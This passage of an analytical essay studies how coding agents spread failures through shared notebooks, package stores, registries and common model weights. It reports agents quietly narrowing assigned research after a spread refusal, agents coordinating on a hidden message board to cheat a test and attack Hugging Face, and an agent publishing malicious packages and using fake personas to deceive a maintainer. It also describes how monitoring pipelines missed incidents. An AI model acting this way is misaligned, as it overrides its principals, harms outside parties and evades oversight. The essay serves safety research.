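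The other is what the monitors look for. In April, Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline had two stages. A model flagged suspicious activity, and a second stage threw out 95% of the flags and passed about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. By August, according to thezvi, researchers were reviewing roughly 50 cases a week by hand. The second stage gave priority to high-risk scenarios such as sabotage of safety research. On two occasions, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents and the second passed on neither, which Anthropic thinks was probably due to that priority. So a system designed to catch saboteurs let through two fairly large pieces of carelessness. (Whoever lost the jobs presumably noticed anyway, and Anthropic relies on this sort of informal monitoring too.)

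Anthropic expects a model that takes harmful actions to repeat them, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it attacks exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is highest when *p* = 1/*n* and is then about 37% for large *n*. Even at that rate, the model has about a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice, and a second attack gives monitors another chance to catch it.

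When agents read the same file, we can't assume that they misbehave independently. On most days no agent would do anything wrong, and then hundreds would on the same day. Monitors are more likely to catch at least one of 200 attempts than one of two. But when attempts are independent, the company may have weeks to investigate the first before the second happens. If one file triggers all 200, most may be over before anyone has looked into the first alarm. The argument therefore holds up reasonably well if the company can reverse the damage, and rather badly otherwise.

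### A refusal that spread through a notebook

Two incidents from 2026 allow a rough test of these arguments. In the smaller one, Anthropic had several Claude agents search for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's August report, the agents shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. Researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress mainly through scores, datasets and summaries.

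One agent noted a concern in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but it decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and later agents made the same choice. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone thought progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found that the refusal had spread across several agents.

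In one respect this is better evidence about accidental spread than most of the experiments, because nobody planted the content. Papadopoulos and colleagues had bred their ideas to be contagious. Here, an agent wrote down a decision about its work, as agents often do, and other agents adopted it. The agent had no larger goal and made no apparent effort to recruit others. The notebook worked much as an instruction file would.

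However, the agents were all Claude models with the same task, so they may have had the same reservations about it. The note might have persuaded only agents that were already close to refusing. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare these agents with others that did the same work without the notebook.

The case partly counts against Anthropic's reply. The text was in one place, in a form that people could read, at a company with unusually many employees who would care about it, yet nobody read it for three days. The problem was found only because someone sensed that things were going slowly. On the other hand, three days does count as "a few days", the refusal reached only several agents, and nobody has reported lasting harm. Anthropic's claim was about hundreds of instances, and a refusal on that scale would presumably have slowed the work more visibly. According to *Anthropic's AI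 Risk Report*, the company was more troubled by what the episode implied for later research, when fewer people may be involved and agents may stop writing their reasons into shared text.

thezvi guesses that the process was at fault, perhaps along with a lack of trust, and argues that an agent that is going to refuse needs the freedom to refuse openly. But thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice bigger problems. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

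### A message board in a package store

Those events started in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was not supposed to have contact with the others, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. The store's designers had not designed it to keep its users' activity separate, and any agent that could install packages could also leave messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research.

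Agents had been using the store in this way since 12 May, when, according to OpenAI, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed and left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and over time they added their own. They didn't have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the store.

An internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked it to agents using the store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after an outage, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate what the agents had been doing there. On 8 July, agents created a new board by a different method. OpenAI notes that the model behind these agents had been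 in training while the first board was available, so it may have learned to look for one. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, more than two months after the first notes.

This failure differs from the one in the notebook. Anthropic argues that because people can read the text, somebody will notice and the company can then respond. At OpenAI, people noticed more than once, but the response fell short. The people who saw the board didn't treat it as an emergency, and anyone who might have didn't know enough about it.

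Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the new board and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so some details may be wrong.

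### Who joined, and what they had in common

The 90% figure comes from an unusual group of agents. The test's developers had unintentionally made about 30% to 40% of its targets impossible to break into by the required method. Agents with an impossible task searched widely for a way to cheat, which is usually how they found the store and then the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, just 6% of them took part. The agents that joined the attack had already found an unauthorised channel, most of them while looking for a way to cheat. An agent with an ordinary job in a codebase might be much harder to draw in.

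About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not intend to release. So some of the behavior that appears to have spread between agents may instead have come from the model they shared.

But selection and a shared model don't explain the timing. After agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it on the board, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and went after the same target. Agents cheating independently would probably have chosen different targets. Most of the agents seem to have arrived willing to cheat and then found a common project on the board.

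A few agents did a lot of the organising. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. It often assigned other agents to act as recruiters. The goal was only to pass a test that many of the agents couldn't pass honestly. So reckless agents can recruit others, at least when they are stuck and the others can help.

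Anderson reports that OpenAI had trained its agents to work under the direction of another agent, and that the company believes this training played an important role in making them defer to each other. If other companies train agents for teamwork in the same way, their agents may be just as deferential to what they find in a shared codebase.

### Safeguards that were off

OpenAI ran the test without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that it uses in its products, in order to measure everything the models could do. Anderson notes that monitoring was off as well. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may well be right, and if so, the eleven days between the new board and its detection are weak evidence about ordinary internal coding. But staff had seen the earlier board without those guardrails, and seeing it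 made little difference.

OpenAI isn't the only company with such gaps. As of April, Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline also left out most evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), although a separate system monitored training. At OpenAI, nobody stopped the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had yielded little that helped with cheating.

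### A message board is not a codebase

A codebase is safer in some ways than a package store used for messages, and riskier in others. Nobody reviewed what the agents wrote in the store, and they could hold something like a conversation there. A codebase is a poor place to organise an attack because a change usually waits for review before it reaches the main version, and a thousand agents messaging each other would fill the history with strange commits.

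But agents had to find the board, and most of those that found it were trying to cheat. An instruction file goes to every agent, including those that would have reported the board, and they receive it as trusted guidance. A codebase is therefore better suited to spreading a shortcut that well-behaved agents will follow than a plan they would refuse. So the 90% could be too high for an attack plan in a repository and still be weak evidence about a note on fingerprint checks.

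In security tests by UK AISI, instances of Claude Mythos 5 also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less egregious than the OpenAI case. Still, the tests suggest that unauthorised coordination isn't limited to one company's models or to one badly separated store.

### From "very low" to "low"

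In February 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk of misaligned actions by its models in high-stakes settings as "very low". In April, it kept that rating for Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than for previous models. In August, it raised the rating to "low".

The discussion of context-dependent misalignment in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* is probably the most relevant to a monorepo. It reports that Anthropic still judges the expected harm from unknown cases to be low, though with less confidence than it has in ruling out misalignment that appears across many situations. Anthropic argues mainly that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This is a better argument against the risk from a scheming agent than from hundreds of careless ones, which don't need to carry out a plan. thezvi finds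 the evidence weak and leans towards a rating of "medium".

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the new rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Neither the notebook nor spread through shared code was the stated reason. Two weeks earlier, the company had disclosed the three break-ins its retrospective review had found, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic said that these events had made it more uncertain, but that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low".

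## Widely used packages and public registries

A bad line in a company's monorepo reaches only that company's agents. It gets into other companies' code mainly when the company publishes it in a package.

Suppose an agent at the ferry company is working on the date-handling package, which the company publishes on npm. A test fails because the code rejects an impossible date, 31 April, and the agent removes the check to make the test pass. The company publishes the result as version 2.4.1. Thousands of projects could have the change within days, though no outside developer has approved it and probably none has heard of it.

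### How a release gets into other projects

A project's direct dependencies are the packages it lists by name, and its indirect dependencies are the other packages that must be installed for those to work. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) examined 10,000 active GitHub projects that use npm. The median project shipped with 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, or 23 and 848 with development tools included. The ratio varies a lot, and *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) found npm packages with up to 76 times as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

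npm identifies each version of a package by three numbers. By convention, maintainers raise the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature, and the first for a change that could break other people's programs. A project can ask for one exact version, but by default npm records a range that accepts fixes and new features. A project that started with 2.4.0 would accept anything below 3.0.0, so it could pick up 2.4.1 at its next fresh install without anyone editing a file. Security fixes arrive in the same way, which is a good reason for having ranges.

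Many projects also keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency, direct or indirect. This keeps 2.4.1 out until someone regenerates the file. But a package can't pass its lock file on to the projects that install it. Developers can also pin their direct dependencies to exact versions, but this does little about the indirect ones. When He and colleagues simulated pinning in 20,000 packages and projects, the average number of places where an update could enter automatically fell only from 432 to 428. In projects with about 500 or more dependencies, pinning increased the exposure, because of how npm chooses between conflicting versions.

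A package can also run code before any program uses it. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, point out that npm packages can include install scripts, which run during installation with the user's permissions. If a coding agent installs the package, the script runs with the agent's permissions.

The projects that install version 2.4.1 get a flaw, but their agents behave as they did before. Thousands of programs now accept 31 April as a valid date because they share one piece of code, which is closer to a common cause than to spread. It becomes codebase-mediated spread only if agents also pick up the behaviour that produced the flaw, perhaps by imitating the package's code or following advice in its documentation. Packages therefore mainly distribute code, and it is much less clear how far they can pass on agents' habits.

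### A few packages reach almost everything

Zimmermann and colleagues mapped the dependencies among all 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. Anyone who installed an average package was trusting about 80 others, which 40 maintainers controlled. The five packages with the widest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 direct or indirect dependents, about a fifth to a quarter of the registry. Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of it.

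Only about 24,500 packages, or less than 4%, had ten or more others depending on them. If an agent had made a careless release of a package picked at random, the release would probably have reached fewer than ten others.

The imbalance seems to have lasted, at least on PyPI. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) simulated how changes in a package's maintenance affect the packages that rely on it, and attributed about 80% of the total impact to 0.10% of packages. The danger from careless agents therefore depends heavily on how much they work on these few packages and who checks that work.

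The same concentration helps defenders. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking new releases of the 1,500 most relied-upon packages would cut the number of unchecked packages in an average installation tenfold. Hao He and colleagues found that pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their pinned dependency versions on to the projects that install them.

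Ordinary security flaws suggest that a defect can spread widely without doing much harm. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that the most common known vulnerability directly affected 24,882 packages. For most of the period that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, 30% to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a published flaw that nobody had fixed. npm still kept working, and many such flaws are hard to exploit. The ferry company's missing check would probably be another minor defect of this kind.

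Some failures happen without an attacker. In March 2016, the removal of a small package called left-pad made a large share of npm unavailable because many other packages depended on it. An agent could cause a similar failure by deleting or breaking a widely used package. A faulty update, like CrowdStrike's in 2024, can also cause one.

### Two hours of chalk and debug

The best evidence on how fast a bad release travels comes from attacks. On 8 September 2025, an attacker tricked Josh Junon, who maintains several very popular npm packages, into giving up control of an npm account. The attacker then published malicious versions of eighteen packages, including chalk, which colours terminal text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. Together, the packages had about 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to Eriksen's *We Got Lucky*.

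The malicious versions were available for about two hours. Eriksen cites an estimate of roughly 2.6 million downloads in that time, a thousandth of the packages' usual weekly total. At their usual rate, the packages would have had about 31 million downloads in two hours, so only about one download in twelve fetched a malicious version. Lock files and exact version requirements probably account for much of the difference.

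A download isn't an installation either. A contributor to *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on the Python developers' forum, explains that mirror sites automatically download everything on PyPI, sometimes repeatedly, so 600 downloads don't mean 600 affected people. (The count can also err the other way, since a company may download a package once and install it on many machines.)

The security company Wiz had a more direct measure, because it can see what is in its customers' cloud systems. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that 99% of cloud environments already contained at least one of the packages, and that at least 10% contained the malicious code after the two-hour attack.

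The damage was tiny by comparison. The code acted only when it ran in the browser of someone making a cryptocurrency payment, where it replaced the recipient's address with one of the attacker's. Arkham's *Hacker behind largest NPM compromise in history has stolen $500* (2025) found $505 in the attacker's account. Wiz thinks the main harm was the many hours companies spent making sure they were safe.

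Eriksen attributes the small loss to luck. The attacker happened to want cryptocurrency, but could have used the same access to steal passwords or encrypt files for ransom. This seems right. The quick removal helped, but by then the code was already in a tenth of cloud environments, and the attacker had chosen what it would do there.

### Worms that publish themselves

Unlike the malicious version of chalk, a worm called Shai-Hulud, which appeared a few days later, could spread to other packages by itself. It searched infected machines for an npm token, a credential that lets its holder publish packages. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the worm then copied itself into the 20 most popular packages that the token could publish and released new versions of them. It got into more than 180 packages.

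One infected developer could therefore produce up to 20 infected packages, and only a few of the people who installed those had to have tokens of their own for the worm's reproduction number to exceed one. The spread didn't depend on persuading any agent, so the adoption rates from the experiments with notes and messages don't apply.

ChainDrop, a new version of the worm, spread much faster. On 4 August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage package. The worm reached more than 400 packages within four hours, according to OffSeq's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*. Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, counts 444 packages with about two billion downloads a month, but CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports at least 868 packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* gives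 a lower figure of 1.3 billion monthly downloads.

The two billion downloads are the packages' normal traffic and include every harmless version. npm removed the infected versions quickly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in 10 environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories that matched its way of exporting stolen data. Unit 42 can detect only some infections, so the true number is surely higher, but it is probably far below the download figure. Integrity360 lists Deliveroo and ServiceTitan among the organisations affected.

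The damage ChainDrop did is harder to estimate because the worm stole credentials, including keys to cloud services, that a thief can use long after npm has removed the package. Antipov warns that cleaning up a repository isn't enough, because a stolen token may still work.

ChainDrop also spread through repositories and the settings of coding tools. It used a stolen GitHub credential to add start-up commands to the configuration files of the VS Code editor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opening an affected branch in either tool could then run the worm, even if the developer had never installed an infected package. The tool ran the command from the file without any decision by the model.

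### How a careless release would differ

A careless release can't copy itself by stealing a token or publishing itself inside another package, so it spreads only as fast as other projects install it. It is also unlikely to do the most damaging thing its position allows, whereas an attacker can choose to do that.

The agent also has advantages over the chalk and ChainDrop attackers, who first had to take over a maintainer's account. An agent that maintains a package may already have permission to publish. Its careless release may also stay available for longer than two hours, because security companies search new packages for hidden code and stolen credentials, and 2.4.1 contains neither. Developers would notice within hours if the release crashed every program that used it, but if its only fault were accepting 31 April as a date, it could remain for years.

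So the attacks are good evidence that a release can reach a tenth of cloud environments in a morning. But we can't infer from them how often an agent would accidentally make a seriously harmful release, or whether one agent's release would make the next agent more likely to do the same.

### Two incidents with Claude Mythos 5

In 2026, agents themselves tried to get malicious code into public software. The two main cases were separate incidents, though both involved Claude Mythos 5 in a security test and they became public within a week of each other. Anthropic says its assessment of the PyPI upload doesn't cover the incident that UK AISI reported.

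| | Upload to PyPI | Pressure on a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Anthropic, with an outside partner | UK AISI |
| Internet access | open by mistake | open on purpose |
| Route into public software | a new package | a change to an existing project |
| Agents involved | one | several, in separate runs |
| What stopped the code | PyPI's automatic checks | a warning from a student and the maintainer's refusal |
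| Known harm | entry to a security vendor's database | none |

The model uploaded a package because it had found a document telling staff at the test's fictional company to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. If the model published a package with that name, the company's machines would install it. Getting an account took most of the session. The model began looking for an email address at around its 85th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. It was preparing another malicious package when the session ended.

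PyPI removed the package within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. As far as anyone knows, the package reached no ordinary users, and the company it harmed was a security vendor.

PyPI (2026) distinguishes malware in a new package, which depends on a typing mistake or on persuading people to install it, from malware inside a package that people already use. Mythos 5 published a new package that nobody depended on, so the figure of fifteen is not a useful estimate of what an agent could reach. The same code in keyv could have reached that package's existing users.

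The test is more informative about recklessness. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company later decided that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%. When told outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model stopped using that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

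Reminders also lost much of their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last message it saw limited it to the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when that message came three turns earlier. A rule about publishing that an agent reads at the start of a long session might lose its effect in the same way, though Anthropic tested a rather different situation, in which the message came in the middle of an attack.

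Newer models did better. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even 30% would be alarming for an agent with permission to publish a popular package. However, the models in the test were told to attack something, which is not part of maintaining a package.

### Messages left on GitHub

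UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent opened a pull request with malicious code in a public project, which SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies as myNetwork. The agent had researched the maintainers and invented several people to press one of them to accept the change. When a student warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, the agent used another false account to discredit the student. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

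This agent was trying to solve its assigned exercise, and in that sense it was reckless rather than ambitious. But it persistently deceived people, which the map agent at the ferry company would never need to do.

The messages between runs are closer to codebase-mediated spread. The runs were supposed to be independent, but one agent left messages in a public GitHub repository offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found these and used them.

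The later agents mainly got help from GitHub with something they were already trying to do. Anderson therefore applies the same caution here as to the OpenAI message board, which mostly attracted agents already looking for ways to cheat.

AISI attributes some of the behaviour to its own setup. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

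### Packages that change what agents read

In 2025, NVIDIA found that a malicious dependency can rewrite a project's AGENTS.md file, and that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then follows the new instructions. OpenAI concluded that this didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this assessment fair because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine.

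OpenAI's argument is strong for a single machine. A package that can rewrite AGENTS.md can usually also rewrite the program or steal any credentials it can reach, so going through the agent gives the attacker little extra power on that machine.

The argument is weaker when we consider other machines. A dependency that alters a program makes one set of changes, but an altered instruction file affects each new task an agent does. If someone commits the file to a monorepo, it also reaches agents on projects that never installed the package, and it stays there after the company removes the package. ChainDrop is some evidence that attackers see a benefit in this. The worm could already run code on its victims' machines, but it still wrote to their coding tools' settings, which gave it a way to reach people who hadn't installed anything.

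OpenAI's reply also assumes that the dependency is malicious, but a package with no malicious code could still include bad advice in its installation guide, such as "If the fingerprint check fails, turn it off." An agent whose installation has just failed has good reason to open the guide. It might follow the advice, then write it into its own project's AGENTS.md to save the next agent the trouble. No malicious code would have run, so a malware scanner would have nothing to detect. The package would bring the advice to many companies, and agents would copy it within each one. A popular package could spread a reckless habit this way, as well as a flaw, although no incident so far has followed this pattern and agents often ignore ordinary documents.

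## Why copies of one model fail alike

Suppose a freight company has never installed the ferry company's packages or seen its files, but its coding agents use the same model as the ferry company's map agent. If one of them downloads a file that fails its fingerprint check, it may well switch the check off too. Nothing has passed between the two agents, so their failures have a common cause in the model they share, and cleaning up instruction files wouldn't have prevented either failure. If copies of a model behave enough alike, many agents could fail together without sharing a repository, and codebase-mediated spread might add little to the existing problem.

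### The same context, the same choice

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software running it picks one partly by chance. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), so they assign the same probabilities when they get the same context. If one response, such as switching off a check, has a probability of 90%, about 90% of the copies will choose it. Their responses will vary much more if ten different options have a probability of 10% each.

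In its study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic found that copies often strongly favoured particular choices even when almost any choice would have worked. When 30 agents started at the same time in an early version of a game-building test, 18 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". Agents asked to write short stories on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the company asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have avoided this overlap by messaging each other, but they did not, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

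*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 16 models on tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. With no reward for matching, each model agreed with an independent copy of itself substantially more often than people agreed with each other. When the researchers rewarded different answers, people gave the same answer only 3.5% of the time, but copies still did so 27% of the time. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but presumably some copies then chose the same obscure answer.

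Part of this likeness comes from a usual step in training, in which a model learns to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared an open model before and after this step. The correlation between copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the copies always err together, rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version of the model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

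*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that a model tends to repeat its own security flaws in the code it writes for unrelated applications, and that many of these flaws remain when the request is reworded. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Pro, particular features brought back the same flaws 51% of the time.

### A flooded queue and a turf war

When 18 agents choose the same branch name, they cause some confusion but no other harm. Similar behavior is more dangerous when agents share a limited resource. In another test, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. A single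 agent behaving this way would probably have caused no trouble. The group failed because all the agents had the same idea without needing to copy it from one another.

Copies of a model can also work against each other. In a third test, three instances of the same model each had to move a server program from Python to another language. The company gave each instance a different target language and didn't tell it about the other instances. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

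The outcome of these conflicts depended on the model. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, agents apologised in commit messages or text files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

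A difference of one instruction was enough to make copies work against each other. This is mildly reassuring, because agents that obstruct each other are unlikely to produce one large failure together, and somebody will probably notice the conflict. But the copies still misread each other and escalated in the same way. The ferry company's map agent and booking agent have no such conflict, since both are working toward a build that passes.

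These were small groups of Claude models that started with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that agents built on the same model may fail together, but adds that evidence of this from deployed systems is limited.

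### How likeness changes the worst day

Suppose *N* agents each fail with probability *q*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The average number of failures is *Nq*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

*Nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Each agent contributes *q*(1 − *q*) on its own and an extra *ρq*(1 − *q*) for each of the *N* − 1 others, which gives the term in square brackets.

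The table covers 100 agents, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation between agents | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | Chance that at least 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | depends on the pattern of failures |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 1% |

If 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, 50 of them will never fail at once in practice when their failures are independent, but all 100 will fail together 1% of the time when their failures are fully correlated.

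The middle row has no single answer, because a correlation can arise in different ways. Two copies in exactly the same circumstances still make their random picks separately. Their failures are correlated because some circumstances are riskier than others for every copy. (For agents like this, *ρ* equals the variance of the failure probability across circumstances, divided by *q*(1 − *q*).)

Suppose that on one occasion in eleven, each of 100 agents has an 11% chance of failing, and that no agent fails the rest of the time. The correlation between agents' failures is about 0.1. About eleven agents fail on each of those occasions, and the chance of 50 failures is negligible. Now suppose that all 100 agents fail on one occasion in 1,000, and that each has a 0.9% chance of failing the rest of the time. The correlation is again about 0.1, so the standard deviation of the number of failures is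 about the same, but the chance of at least 50 failures is now about one in 1,000.

To know how bad its worst day could be, a company needs to know whether any single trigger would make nearly every copy fail. It can't tell this from a measured correlation between failures. One bad line in a file that every agent loads is an obvious candidate for such a trigger.

Begin and colleagues tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions, each with two possible answers. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, compared with 0.40 between different models. They used the formula *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] to estimate the effective number of independent agents, where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the average correlation. By this measure, ten copies count as about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective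 number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.5 here. In their tests, 40 copies did little better than ten.

The 0.68 figure should not go into the table. It comes from questions chosen to trick people, and one of these models, tested alone, got about 30% of them wrong. Nobody has measured the correlation for rare, serious mistakes in a repository.

### Whether a mixture of models would help

In farming, monoculture means planting one crop everywhere, so that a single disease can destroy it all. Computer security has long used the same idea. Much of the recent work on monoculture in AI goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which argued that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing like a disease strikes it.

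In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and whichever firm hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If each used its own recruiter, the second firm would have an independent ranking, and its first choice would often still be available. Under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be just accurate enough that each firm does best by using it, whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

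Companies may face a similar choice with coding agents. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents at work every day, and Claude Code was the most widely adopted. Each company may be right to choose the best agent it can get, even if this leaves them all exposed to the same mistakes. But the hiring result doesn't show that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. Both papers are about somewhat worse decisions on average. A catastrophe would more likely resemble the older worry about monoculture, that a single disease could strike every plant at once.

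Using models from several companies reduces shared failures less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So the gain from mixing models may shrink as they improve.

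In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested something closer to real work. They had coding agents with models from several companies each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran 48 working versions on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs of failing versions from the same coding tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from different tools, the share was not much lower, at 87 of 158 (55%).

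Most of the shared failures came from an easy mistake in geometry. The program needed the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many versions computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. In the original 1986 experiment, programmers at two universities wrote the program without contact with each other, and their failures were also correlated. So some of the similarity between the agents' failures comes from the task.

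Mixing versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from three versions, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs.

Shared security flaws follow a similar pattern. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests and found largely the same kinds of flaw, with only three flaws unique to one model. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker could exploit such flaws across codebases that have nothing to do with each other. (It also found them getting past AI reviewers, which may share the author's blind spots.)

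The similarity between models is easy to exaggerate, though. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the first paper's similarity threshold even when they expressed different ideas. But some of the effect remained. When 15 models from three companies were asked for a metaphor about time in the second study, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

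### What the repository adds

Suppose 100 of the ferry company's agents run into the failing fingerprint check. If 90 of them would switch it off anyway, a note in AGENTS.md can affect at most the other ten, and the repository would mostly be a record of what the model already does. If only one would switch it off unprompted, but that agent writes the note and a tenth of the others follow it, the number of failures rises from one to about eleven. So a repository adds most to failures that are rare without it, because it can spread one copy's unlikely choice to other copies.

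The note can also affect agents that would never have faced the choice, as it did with the booking agent.

Some direct evidence on the size of the repository's contribution comes from Sun and colleagues, who kept the model and the task the same and changed only the nearby code. A common cause therefore can't explain the differences they found, which ranged from a few percentage points to about 35. The model's own habits and the repository both seem to matter, in proportions that depend on the task.

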